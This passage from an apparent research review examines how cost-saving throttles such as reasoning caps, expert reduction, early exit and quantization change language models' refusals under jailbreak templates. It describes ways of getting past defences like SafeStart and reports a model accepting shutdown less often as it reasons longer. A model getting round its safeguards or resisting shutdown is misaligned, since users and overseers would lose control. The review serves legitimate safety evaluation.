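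This late drop fits Ri and colleagues' finding that models tend to commit to complying or refusing very early. A cap of a few hundred tokens may come too late to change the decision. The caps that made a difference on WildJailbreak were close to switching thinking off, and switching it off cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 50.0% to 19.3%.

The effect of reasoning length can also change direction within one model. Jiang and colleagues tried shortening, lengthening and removing the R1 models' thinking, and each change made the models safer than their default. They suggest that a model forced to continue has time to reflect on the unsafe parts of its reasoning. If so, the default length gave the model enough time to reason its way to an answer but not enough to reconsider it.

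Longer reasoning can make a model's behaviour worse even when nobody is attacking it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they think. One kind of question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer.

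The researchers also asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. A cap on reasoning length chosen to prevent Sonnet 4's decline would have had no such benefit in the other two models. Sonnet 4's result is weak evidence of danger, although it has attracted attention as a sign of self-preservation. The questions test what a model writes about a hypothetical situation, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends.

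Effort settings can have an uneven effect on physical safety too. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested models that control an agent moving through an environment in real time. OpenAI's Sol had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher setting. An operator who tested only the low and higher settings would miss the lower collision count at medium.

### A model trained to keep to a length

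In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used StrongREJECT questions but found the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They trained it further on harmful and harmless prompts, each with an added instruction, such as to think for 2,000 tokens. The reward combined a safety score from Llama Guard 3 with a penalty for missing the requested length. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model the same way.

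They then tested the models on 60 jailbreak prompts at requested reasoning lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The share of safe answers rose with the length. In the original model, accuracy on science, law-school admission and mathematics questions also rose with the length.

The length limit came from training that also rewarded safe answers, so this result doesn't show that a cap would weaken refusals in an ordinary model. The model had learned to use its reasoning to reach a safe answer, and shortening it took away some of what the model had learned. The R1 models in Chen and colleagues' test had no such training, and their extra reasoning more often led them to comply. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A fair test would use budget forcing to cut off reasoning in both the original model and the safety-trained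 one at the same four lengths.

Training a model to keep to a length also changes it in ways that a runtime setting does not. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens. Forcing the trained model to think for longer afterwards didn't restore the gains that the original model got from longer reasoning. This kind of training is harder to undo than a cap in the decoder, which an operator can lift for the next request.

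Balaji and colleagues also lowered the precision of their safety-trained models' weights from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. At 512 tokens of reasoning, going to 4 bits cut the share of safe answers from 40% to 10%, or from 24 of the 60 prompts to 6, which is too large a drop to be chance. In the original model, 4-bit weights also lowered scores on all three ordinary tests, so this throttle made the models both less capable and less safe. Going to 8 bits lowered safety by 3% to 7%, or roughly two to four prompts, which could easily be noise.

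They argue that a model at lower precision can make up the loss by reasoning for longer, because it writes tokens faster. Their safety results give this only weak support. At 8 bits, the small model needed 2,048 tokens to come within 1.4% of the safety it had at 16 bits with 1,024 tokens, and it took 19.1 seconds instead of 14.9.

### Predicting the effect of a cap

An operator can reasonably guess how a shorter reasoning limit will affect some threats. When the prompt states a clear rule and the attacker sees only the answer, a shorter limit will probably make the model easier to attack, as it did for OpenAI's models and most of the open models. When users can read the reasoning, a shorter limit will probably reduce leaks. There is no general rule for plain harmful requests. Shorter reasoning made the R1 models safer, left Qwen3-8B about as safe as before, and made Balaji and colleagues'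 models less safe.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training data. A model has to understand its input before it can apply a rule to it. In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, for example, slightly altered images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the most reasoning they tried only reduced this to 39%. McDonald and colleagues found that another model gained little from extra reasoning against such images, but gained much more after they trained the part that processes images to withstand them.

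If this is right, a cap on reasoning removes the most protection from the models that developers have defended best, since reasoning helps those models most. But McDonald and colleagues tested attacks on images, and their hypothesis predicts how much extra reasoning will help. It doesn't explain why longer reasoning makes the R1 models comply more often.

Reasoning length may also make no difference. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on office tasks with a target they could reach only by using a forbidden tool. In 840 runs, half at low effort and half at maximum, neither version used the tool. The rules were in the prompt, and the work needed so little thought that even at maximum effort a typical run used fewer than 500 reasoning tokens.

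The test was also less demanding than it might seem from the total of 840 runs. There were only 30 runs in which the agent learned, while it could still use the forbidden tool, that doing so would count towards its target, and only two of those were at low effort. The results are reassuring about routine work with explicit rules, but they provide little evidence about whether low effort makes an agent more likely to cheat when tempted.

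So an operator has to measure the effect at the exact limit it will use, rather than estimate it from results at other limits. On WildJailbreak, tests of the R1 models at 1,024 and 256 tokens would have suggested that the cap did nothing and missed the sharp drop below 32. The tests also need to cover direct requests, planted instructions, and harmful aims split into pieces, because an agent that reads web pages and long documents may face all three, and the same cap can make it safer against one and less safe against another.

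## Running only part of the network: fewer experts, features or layers

Running fewer experts, keeping fewer internal features and stopping at an earlier layer all reduce the arithmetic done for each token. Unlike a cap on reasoning, these throttles affect the model as it reads the user's request and writes the first word of its reply. Ri and colleagues found that whether a reasoning model will refuse is usually determined by then, so these throttles can change whether it refuses as well as how well it answers.

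### What a missing expert changes

A mixture-of-experts layer combines the outputs of the k experts that its router scores highest for the current token:

Output = shared part + w₁ × (expert 1) + … + wₖ × (expert k)

The shared part comes from experts that process every token, which only some models have. Each w is a weight based on the router's score. Lowering k to k′ removes the last terms of the sum.

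Models differ in how they weight the experts that remain. Some use the score itself as the weight. The scores of all the experts add up to 1, so those of the selected few add up to less. Other models rescale the selected weights so that their total is always the same. The table shows both methods for invented scores of 0.16, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06:

| | Four experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without rescaling | 0.16, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.08 |
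| Total | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Weights with rescaling | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.29, 0.24 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without rescaling, the experts' combined weight falls by 15%, about the average loss that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured in Qwen1.5-MoE. The experts then contribute less to the layer's output, and the shared part counts for relatively more. With rescaling, the total stays the same, but each remaining expert counts for more.

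### Nine models with fewer experts

Engineering guidance is to keep about two thirds of the selected experts, because that preserves nearly all of a model's accuracy. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how this affects refusals. They gave nine models 472 harmful requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both with all the usual experts and with about two thirds of them. They sent each request on its own and inside the two jailbreak templates described earlier, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

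A model can answer the same request differently on different runs because the chip's rounding depends on which requests it processes together. To measure this noise, the researchers ran seven of the unmodified models four more times with the requests in a new order. Across 84 comparisons, the harmful compliance rate never changed by more than 2.75 points.

These are the rates under the template that forbids apologies, with asterisks for changes too large to be chance:

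| Model | Active experts | Rescales weights? | Harmful compliance | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 46.6% → 65.0% | +18.4* |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 24.2% → 33.7% | +9.5* |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 43.6% → 50.2% | +6.6* |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 → 6 | No | 45.3% → 47.7% | +2.3 |
| Ling-lite | 6 → 4 | Yes | 41.7% → 42.6% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 6.6% → 5.9% | −0.6 |
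| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 → 4 | No | 37.5% → 36.9% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 10.0% → 5.7% | −4.2* |
| Moonlight | 6 → 4 | Yes | 86.9% → 81.6% | −5.3* |

An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the weaker refusals, because MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points on the eight models where the researchers measured them. Lost accuracy does not explain the weaker refusals, since a 4-bit copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy and complied 8.5 points less often.

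The models at risk seem to be those that don't rescale. All five of them became significantly more compliant at some setting, although two did so only when they lost more experts than in the table. Of the four models that do rescale, only Qwen3 became significantly more compliant, at two experts out of eight, where it could barely do arithmetic. Turning off rescaling in Ling-lite increased its rise in compliance from 0.8 points to 5.7. A lack of rescaling is a useful warning sign, but nine models are too few to establish a rule, and Ling-lite's compliance rose by 6.8 points under the other template even with rescaling on.

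Two people also labelled 587 responses from two of the models without knowing which setting had produced them, and they agreed on 97.3%. By their strict count, which excludes vague or unusable answers, compliance rose by 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE but only 2.5 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The smaller rise could be due to chance, so the evidence against expert reduction is weaker for DeepSeek-V2-Lite than it appears from the table.

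The effect also depends on the jailbreak. Without a template, Qwen1.5-MoE complied with 7.6% of requests at both settings. With a role-play template, using fewer experts raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's compliance by 13.1 points but lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's by 4.4. Testing with a single template could therefore make the same throttle look dangerous, harmless or mildly protective.

### The same saving with a different effect

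Removing an expert from a model that doesn't rescale has two effects, because the layer loses that expert's contribution and its experts' total weight also falls. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated the two. In one test, they removed experts but raised the weights of the others to restore the old total. In another, they kept every expert and only shrank the weights. They also tried replacing the last selected expert with the next one in the ranking, at the same weight. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points:

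| Change to the layer | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Fewer experts, total weight restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| All experts, smaller weights | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Last expert replaced by the next in rank | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

The last two changes save no computation, yet both weakened refusals in all three models. Refusals in these models evidently depend on a fairly exact mixture of experts, and disturbing that mixture can weaken them as much as using fewer experts. Safety training may be partly responsible. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary safety training can work by steering harmful requests towards experts that are already safe, and that the gains collapsed when they restored the original routing.

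The amount of computation removed is a poor guide to the effect on safety. Going from four experts to three in Qwen1.5-MoE removes 12.5% of a layer's expert capacity, as does going from six to five in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but compliance rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.3 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The rule for choosing experts matters just as much. Some serving methods vary the number of experts from token to token. One drops any expert whose weight is below a set fraction of the largest weight. Another, top-p routing, adds experts from the highest weight down until their combined weight passes a threshold. On Qwen1.5-MoE, both kept an average of about 2.9 experts per token while generating text, but compliance fell by only 1.9 points with the first method and rose by 30.1 points with top-p routing. One difference was at the last token of the prompt, where the first method kept an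 average of 3.4 experts and top-p kept 2.4.

### How much worse the answers must get

After Qwen1.5-MoE lost one expert, the usefulness of its harmful answers, Q, would have to fall by about 28% to keep expected harm level (1 − 46.6/65.0 ≈ 0.28). The researchers didn't measure Q, but the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, give a rough idea of how much ability they lost. The table compares the fall in Q needed to break even with the relative fall in the maths score:

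| Model | Active experts | Fall in Q needed | Fall in maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 28% | 4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 2 | 32% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 13% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 3 | 23% | 10% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 28% | 4% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 4 | 60% | 13% |

In every row, the model's loss of ability was much too small to offset its increased compliance with harmful requests. If the quality of Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful help fell by the same 4% as its maths performance, expected harm under this jailbreak would be about a third higher with three experts than with four. Cutting more experts doesn't solve the problem, because compliance keeps rising. With half its experts, OLMoE answered 60.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 24.2% at full strength.

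The human labels don't support the throttle either. Annotators judged that about 59% of the answers Llama Guard flagged at the full setting were harmful, and about 63% at the reduced setting. That puts the true rates of harmful answers at roughly 28% and 41%. This rise is smaller in percentage points than the rise in Llama Guard's flags but larger in proportion, and Q would have to fall by about a third for the throttle to break even.

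Qwen3's answers did become useless when it ran two experts instead of eight, and its maths score fell from 92.7% to 3.1%. The share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful rose from 10.0% to 34.8%, but nearly half of the newly flagged answers were mostly repetition. A second judge, which required a substantive answer, found that compliance fell by 4.7 points. A throttle that severe would be safe enough, but the model would be almost useless to honest users.

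### The first token

On Qwen1.5-MoE, losing one expert turned 101 answers from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. In 92 of those 101 cases, the replies with and without that expert differed from the first token. A model produces the first token at the end of processing the prompt, so an error in that processing can decide whether the reply starts with an apology or with instructions.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues confirmed this by changing the number of experts partway through. When they used fewer experts for only the prompt and the first token, then switched to the full model, they reproduced 91% of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. When they used the full model first and fewer experts afterwards, the rise almost disappeared, with at most 0.9 points remaining on any of the three affected models.

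They also looked for the change inside the model. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction along which the model separates the two. With fewer experts, the activations at the prompt's last token moved towards the harmless side, by 17% of the distance between the averages in Qwen1.5-MoE and 12% in OLMoE. When the researchers moved them back, 97% of the rise caused by the first token disappeared in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Moving them along random directions did not have this effect.

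This shift is small, but in Qwen1.5-MoE it moved 99.6% of the refused requests towards the harmless side. The refusals that failed had moved no further than the ones that held. They failed because the full model had only narrowly refused in the first place. Of the third of refusals where the full model was least confident about its first token, 70% became harmful answers, compared with 13% of the most confident third. An operator could use that confidence to find the refusals at risk before lowering the setting.

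### Running every expert at the start

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose a fix called SafeStart, which runs every expert while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, then switches to fewer experts. It brought harmful compliance on the three affected models back to within 1.3 points of the original level.

The researchers fixed all the settings and then tested 889 new requests. Using fewer experts throughout raised compliance by 21.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 10.3 on OLMoE and 5.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With SafeStart, the rises were 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a result only if they could rule out a rise of 3 points or more, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed that test. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in writing speed when the server handled 8 or 32 requests at once. The gain itself is small on a busy server, because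 a large batch of requests uses almost every expert anyway.

An attacker can get around the repair by delaying the decision until after the protected tokens. On Ling-lite, the template that dictates the opening words raised compliance by 6.8 points without SafeStart and 12.5 points with it. Protecting 32 tokens instead of eight reduced the 12.5-point rise to 1.5 points. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a template that hides the harmful request among other tasks raised compliance by 5.1 points despite SafeStart. The tests used existing templates and did not include attacks written to defeat the repair.

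SafeStart makes a cost-saving setting safer to use, but doesn't turn it into a safety control. When the three models ran all their experts at the start and about half afterwards, compliance stayed within a point of the original on each model, and maths scores fell by 4% to 8%. If harmful help got worse at the same rate, expected harm would also fall by 4% to 8%, but honest users would lose just as much, so selectivity would be about 1.

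An operator could reduce the number of active experts much further after the opening of the response. The model would then refuse about as reliably as before, and anyone who got past the refusal would get a poor answer. This is probably the best way to use expert reduction for safety. However, honest users would also get poor answers unless a monitor applied the further reduction only to suspicious requests.

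### Active-feature budgets

An expert is a large unit that deals with many subjects. Researchers can also break a model's internal numbers into much smaller units called features, some of which match a recognisable idea. They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the numbers inside a finished model.

In the TopK version, the autoencoder scores thousands of candidate features for each input. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the k. It then rebuilds an approximation of the original numbers from the remaining features. The number k is the active-feature budget. To use it as a throttle, an operator would pass the rebuilt numbers to the next layer and lower k to limit the information they can carry. A separate autoencoder adds computation, so this would save computation only in a model designed around such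 features.

This kind of control depends on stable features. If a feature for nerve agents is active for one wording of a question but not for another, a filter or limit based on it will work only some of the time. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with budgets of 32, 64 and 128 features.

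It would be natural to expect a tight budget to make features less stable, since more of them compete for each place. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features, which they define as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs:

| Budget (k) | Rare features that survived a paraphrase | Inputs with a close call at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
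| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The last column explains the result. A larger budget moves the cut-off further down the ranking, where many features have nearly equal scores and a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last place above the cut-off, with a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning, it dropped to 155th and the autoencoder set it to zero. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Common features were stable, and the number of candidate features made little difference.

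A feature for a dangerous subject would probably be rare, since few people ask about nerve agents, so a tight budget might be the better choice for a control. But even at 32 features, about a third of rare features disappeared after a paraphrase, and an attacker can try many paraphrases. With the largest set of candidates, the error in rebuilding the model's numbers was also about 50% higher at 32 features than at 128, and an error like that would affect every subject.

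These results may not carry over to a real throttle. Huang and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each budget k, so each one learned features suited to its own budget. An operator who lowered k in a finished autoencoder would cut features it was trained to use. The results also vary widely between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features survived 98.7% of paraphrases at a budget of 32 and 92.9% at 128, although the larger budget also had four times as many candidates. Training the autoencoder to keep the ranking steady under paraphrase raised survival on new GPT-2 texts from 46.7% to 55.5%, but slightly lowered it in Gemma 2.

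Direct tests of how a feature budget affects responses to harmful requests are hard to find. The expert experiments suggest that such tests should check whether the budget removes features that support refusal, since these can fall below the cut-off just as dangerous ones can. The tests should also look for small shifts at the last token of the prompt, because one was enough to change the first word of Qwen1.5-MoE's response.

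### Leaving before the refusal

Early exit skips the model's final layers. If refusals depended mostly on those layers, a model that exited early would give the harmful answer instead of refusing.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, looked for signs of this in Llama 2 13B, a 40-layer chat model from 2023. In normal use, the model answered 39% of 100 requests that another model had reworded to seem less harmful. The researchers then produced the first token of the reply from an earlier layer instead of the last one. Using the best single layer raised the response rate only to 40%. But the requests that got a response differed from layer to layer, and 55% got a response from at least one layer after the 13th.

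They concluded that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and leaves harmful information in earlier ones. The 40% figure is more relevant to a throttle, because an operator would normally set one exit for everyone. The 55% figure combines results from many layers, and some requests would probably succeed on one of many attempts even if no layer were weaker than the rest. The 55% figure would matter more in a system that chooses an exit for each token, where an attacker could vary the wording to trigger different exits.

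The test also measured only the model's willingness to answer. An automated judge counted any reply that began to answer or showed willingness, even if the answer was useless. Kaplan's arithmetic tests suggest that early exit can severely reduce Q on tasks that need exact answers.

### Leaving the image encoder early

A model that accepts pictures has a second network, the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. A company could save time by skipping some of the encoder's layers. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, first posted in late 2024, tested skipping encoder layers on LLaVA-1.5 and two other open models. They paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, such as a photograph of cars. The language model still ran in full.

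LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the second-to-last of the encoder's 24 layers. The table gives average results for exits from each third of the encoder, on harmful requests from AdvBench and on ordinary questions about pictures:

| Exit from | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after the repair | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–8 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 24.8% |
| Layers 9–16 | 53.5% | 37.8% | 47.3% |
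| Layers 17–24 | 51.2% | 21.6% | 74.1% |

Moving from the last third to the first reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by two thirds and led to more unsafe answers. On a second set of harmful requests, the difference in unsafe answers was only about five points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Bachu and colleagues blame the way developers train these models. Safety training uses pictures that have gone through the usual number of layers. An earlier exit gives the language model a kind of input it did not see in that training, and its refusals don't extend to it. If this is right, the danger comes from any unfamiliar input, and a throttle used during safety training would be much safer than one an operator added later.

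The unsafe answers may be less useful than they appear in the table. When the model exited at layer 7, it responded to a request for bomb instructions by saying that it could make a bomb, without explaining how. Llama Guard marked this as unsafe, as it did a more specific answer from layer 17. A separate model that Bachu and colleagues had trained on human preferences gave the first answer a much better score than the second. On all three sets of requests, answers from the earliest exits scored better on average than those from the latest. Very early exits seem to raise C and lower Q, but we can't tell from these tests which effect is larger.

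They fix this by extending safety training to the early exits. The developer feeds the language model the output of a chosen encoder layer, has it answer harmful requests, and rewards safe answers. This reduced unsafe answers in every row of the table and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than one point. It worked least well for the earliest exits, where the model still gave unsafe answers to about two thirds of the requests. The developer has to include each exit it plans to offer in this training, so an operator can't safely choose a new one at runtime.

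### Early exit as a safeguard

Stopping early can also protect a model when its later layers introduce errors. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) studies prompts that contain misleading material. For example, a user might show the model several posts labelled as hateful or not hateful, then ask it to label another. If the examples have the wrong labels, the model's middle layers often favour the right answer, but its later layers switch to the wrong one because they follow the examples more closely.

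Their system checks the model's confidence after each layer. If the most likely answer has a probability of at least λ, the system gives that answer and stops. If no layer reaches λ, the system ignores the examples and answers as though the user had given none. The researchers choose λ using a set of questions with known answers. For each one they compute

Loss from the examples = error with the examples − error without them

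The method scores each answer 1 if the user's examples made a right answer wrong, −1 if they made a wrong answer right, and 0 if they made no difference. It then picks a λ for which the average score is at most a limit, ε. With ε set at 0.05, users' examples should lower the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points on average.

The statistical method that provides this guarantee accepts only losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work counted every negative loss as zero, which discarded the cases where the examples helped. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to each loss and to the limit, then halve both, so a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525. This keeps all the information and lets the system stop earlier. They tested this approach on nine tasks with five models and report that it ran more than 50% faster than earlier approaches.

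This is the most predictable of the throttles that skip part of the network, because an operator chooses an acceptable loss and gets a setting that meets it. However, the guarantee covers only the average loss. If half of the users give good examples that raise accuracy by 20 points and the other half give bad ones that lower it by 20, the average loss is zero and the system meets its limit despite the serious damage from the bad examples.

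The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the ones used to choose λ. That is reasonable for a nurse who accidentally mislabels a patient's notes, one of the cases the researchers have in mind, but not for an attacker, who can look for prompts unlike anything in the test set. Another problem is that the loss counts wrong answers, while a request for a dangerous procedure leads to harm when the answer is correct. To adapt the method, an operator would need to define the loss as the help given to harmful requests and find a set of such requests that stayed representative as attackers changed their wording.

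## Lower numerical precision

Lower precision, or quantization, rounds the network's numbers but keeps the whole network, whereas cutting experts or layers leaves part of it out. Rounding to 8 bits changes a model very little, including its dangerous abilities. Rounding to 4 bits usually lowers general ability by a few points, and it can make a model refuse much more or much less often, depending on the model and on how the software rounds.

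### Rounding four weights

The simplest method moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

Step = largest weight (ignoring its sign) ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

Take four invented weights: −0.80, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.04. At 4 bits the step is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.1, and at 8 bits it is 0.80 ÷ 128 = 0.00625. The layer multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the results:

| | Weights | Output for (0, 1, 1, 0) | Output for (0, 1, −1, 1) |
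|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.80, 0.33, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 8 bits | −0.80, 0.33125, 0.06875, 0.0375 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 bits | −0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

At 4 bits, the errors in the second and third weights cancel out for the first input but add up for the second, where the output falls by a third. The rounding error is a fixed pattern, so it can damage one behaviour while leaving another intact.

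In practice, software usually rounds weights in small groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own step size. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also use sample text to choose rounded values that keep the model's errors small. The samples are usually general text such as Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the procedure specifically preserves the model's refusals.

Lower precision usually reduces average benchmark scores only slightly. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), quantized Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters kept about 99% of their average score. Small models lose more. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding lowered MMLU scores by 1.8 to 4.1 points for most of them. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), the best 8-bit methods mostly stay within 2.5% of full-precision accuracy, while several 4-bit methods do much worse.

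However, many of a model's answers can change even when its average score barely does. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B scored less than a point below the original but changed 8.1% of its answers. Lower precision also harms some abilities far more than others. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested how well three models recall information when similar material interferes. Their overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 2.4 points at 4 bits, but at high interference, the items that only the original got right outnumbered those that only the 4-bit copy got right by a factor of 2.6 to 20.

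### Copies that pass a quality check

Engineers may check a compressed model's general quality and assume that its refusals have survived too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 45 quantized copies of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. A copy was a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than two points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition and a tenth came close:

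| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers, including the near miss | Largest change in refusals, by the AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K (6 bits) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M (5 bits) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (4 bits) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3 bits) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

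Three of these formats use about 4 bits per weight, yet one barely changed refusals and the other two sometimes destroyed them. An operator who knew only the number of bits could not have predicted this difference.

The worst cases were the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 62 and 68 points less often than the original. Their quality scores, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, rose by more than eight points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the scores probably missed real damage, and some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been useless.

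The smaller drops also depend on how the study counts refusals. It lists one Q3_K_S copy as a hidden danger because of a 13.6-point drop, but by the judge's count no copy in that format changed by more than 8.2 points. The large drops are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and each of the ten copies stayed in its original category, though no human checked the labels.

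Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign inside the models. The direction in a model's activations most closely tied to refusing barely moved in any of the AWQ and GPTQ copies tested, even those that had largely stopped refusing. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both safe and dangerous copies.

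The opening words of refusals were a better indicator, because they became more varied in the dangerous copies. An index of such changes flagged all ten dangerous copies and cleared 23 of the 45, although Kadadekar calibrated the index on the same copies used to test it.

### Danger recognition before the first word

A model might lose some of its ability to recognise danger before its answers get visibly worse. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) looked for this at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they counted how many of the 100 vocabulary tokens that the model's internal state most favoured were related to risk, illegality or refusal. They compared 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The recognition score is the probability that a random harmful request has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition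 and 1 means perfect recognition.

Lowering the weights from 16 bits to 8 changed the score by at most 0.011. The table shows what happened at 4 bits, along with the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

| Model | Recognition score, 16 → 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
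| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, words about complying also became slightly more prominent for harmful requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural results don't support that, since harmful answers did not increase in any of the six models. The internal measure could be an early warning of failures under jailbreaks, which they did not test. Until someone shows that it predicts such failures, the rate of harmful answers is better evidence.

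### Is it quantization, or any small disturbance?

When a 4-bit copy refuses less, the cause could be something particular to its rounding error. It could also be that refusals are fragile and any disturbance of that size would weaken them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, provide a rough comparison. They quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, separately, added random noise to its weights:

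| Change to the model | General accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Weakest weight noise | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% |

The results with 4-bit weights count against lower precision as a throttle. Compliance with harmful requests nearly doubled, so the usefulness of harmful answers, Q, would have to fall by about half to keep expected harm from rising, but general accuracy fell by less than 4%.

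The weakest noise reduced accuracy about as much as 4-bit weights did but raised compliance by 4 points, compared with 10 for the 4-bit weights. This suggests that quantization weakens refusals more than random noise does. However, the noise and the rounding error differ in size and in how they are spread over the network. Liu and colleagues added noise at one scale to every weight, whereas rounding error is larger in groups that contain a large weight.

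*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) makes a fairer comparison. It runs two tests on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the forced start, the software writes the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continues from there. In the free start, the model writes the whole reply itself, to 400 disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

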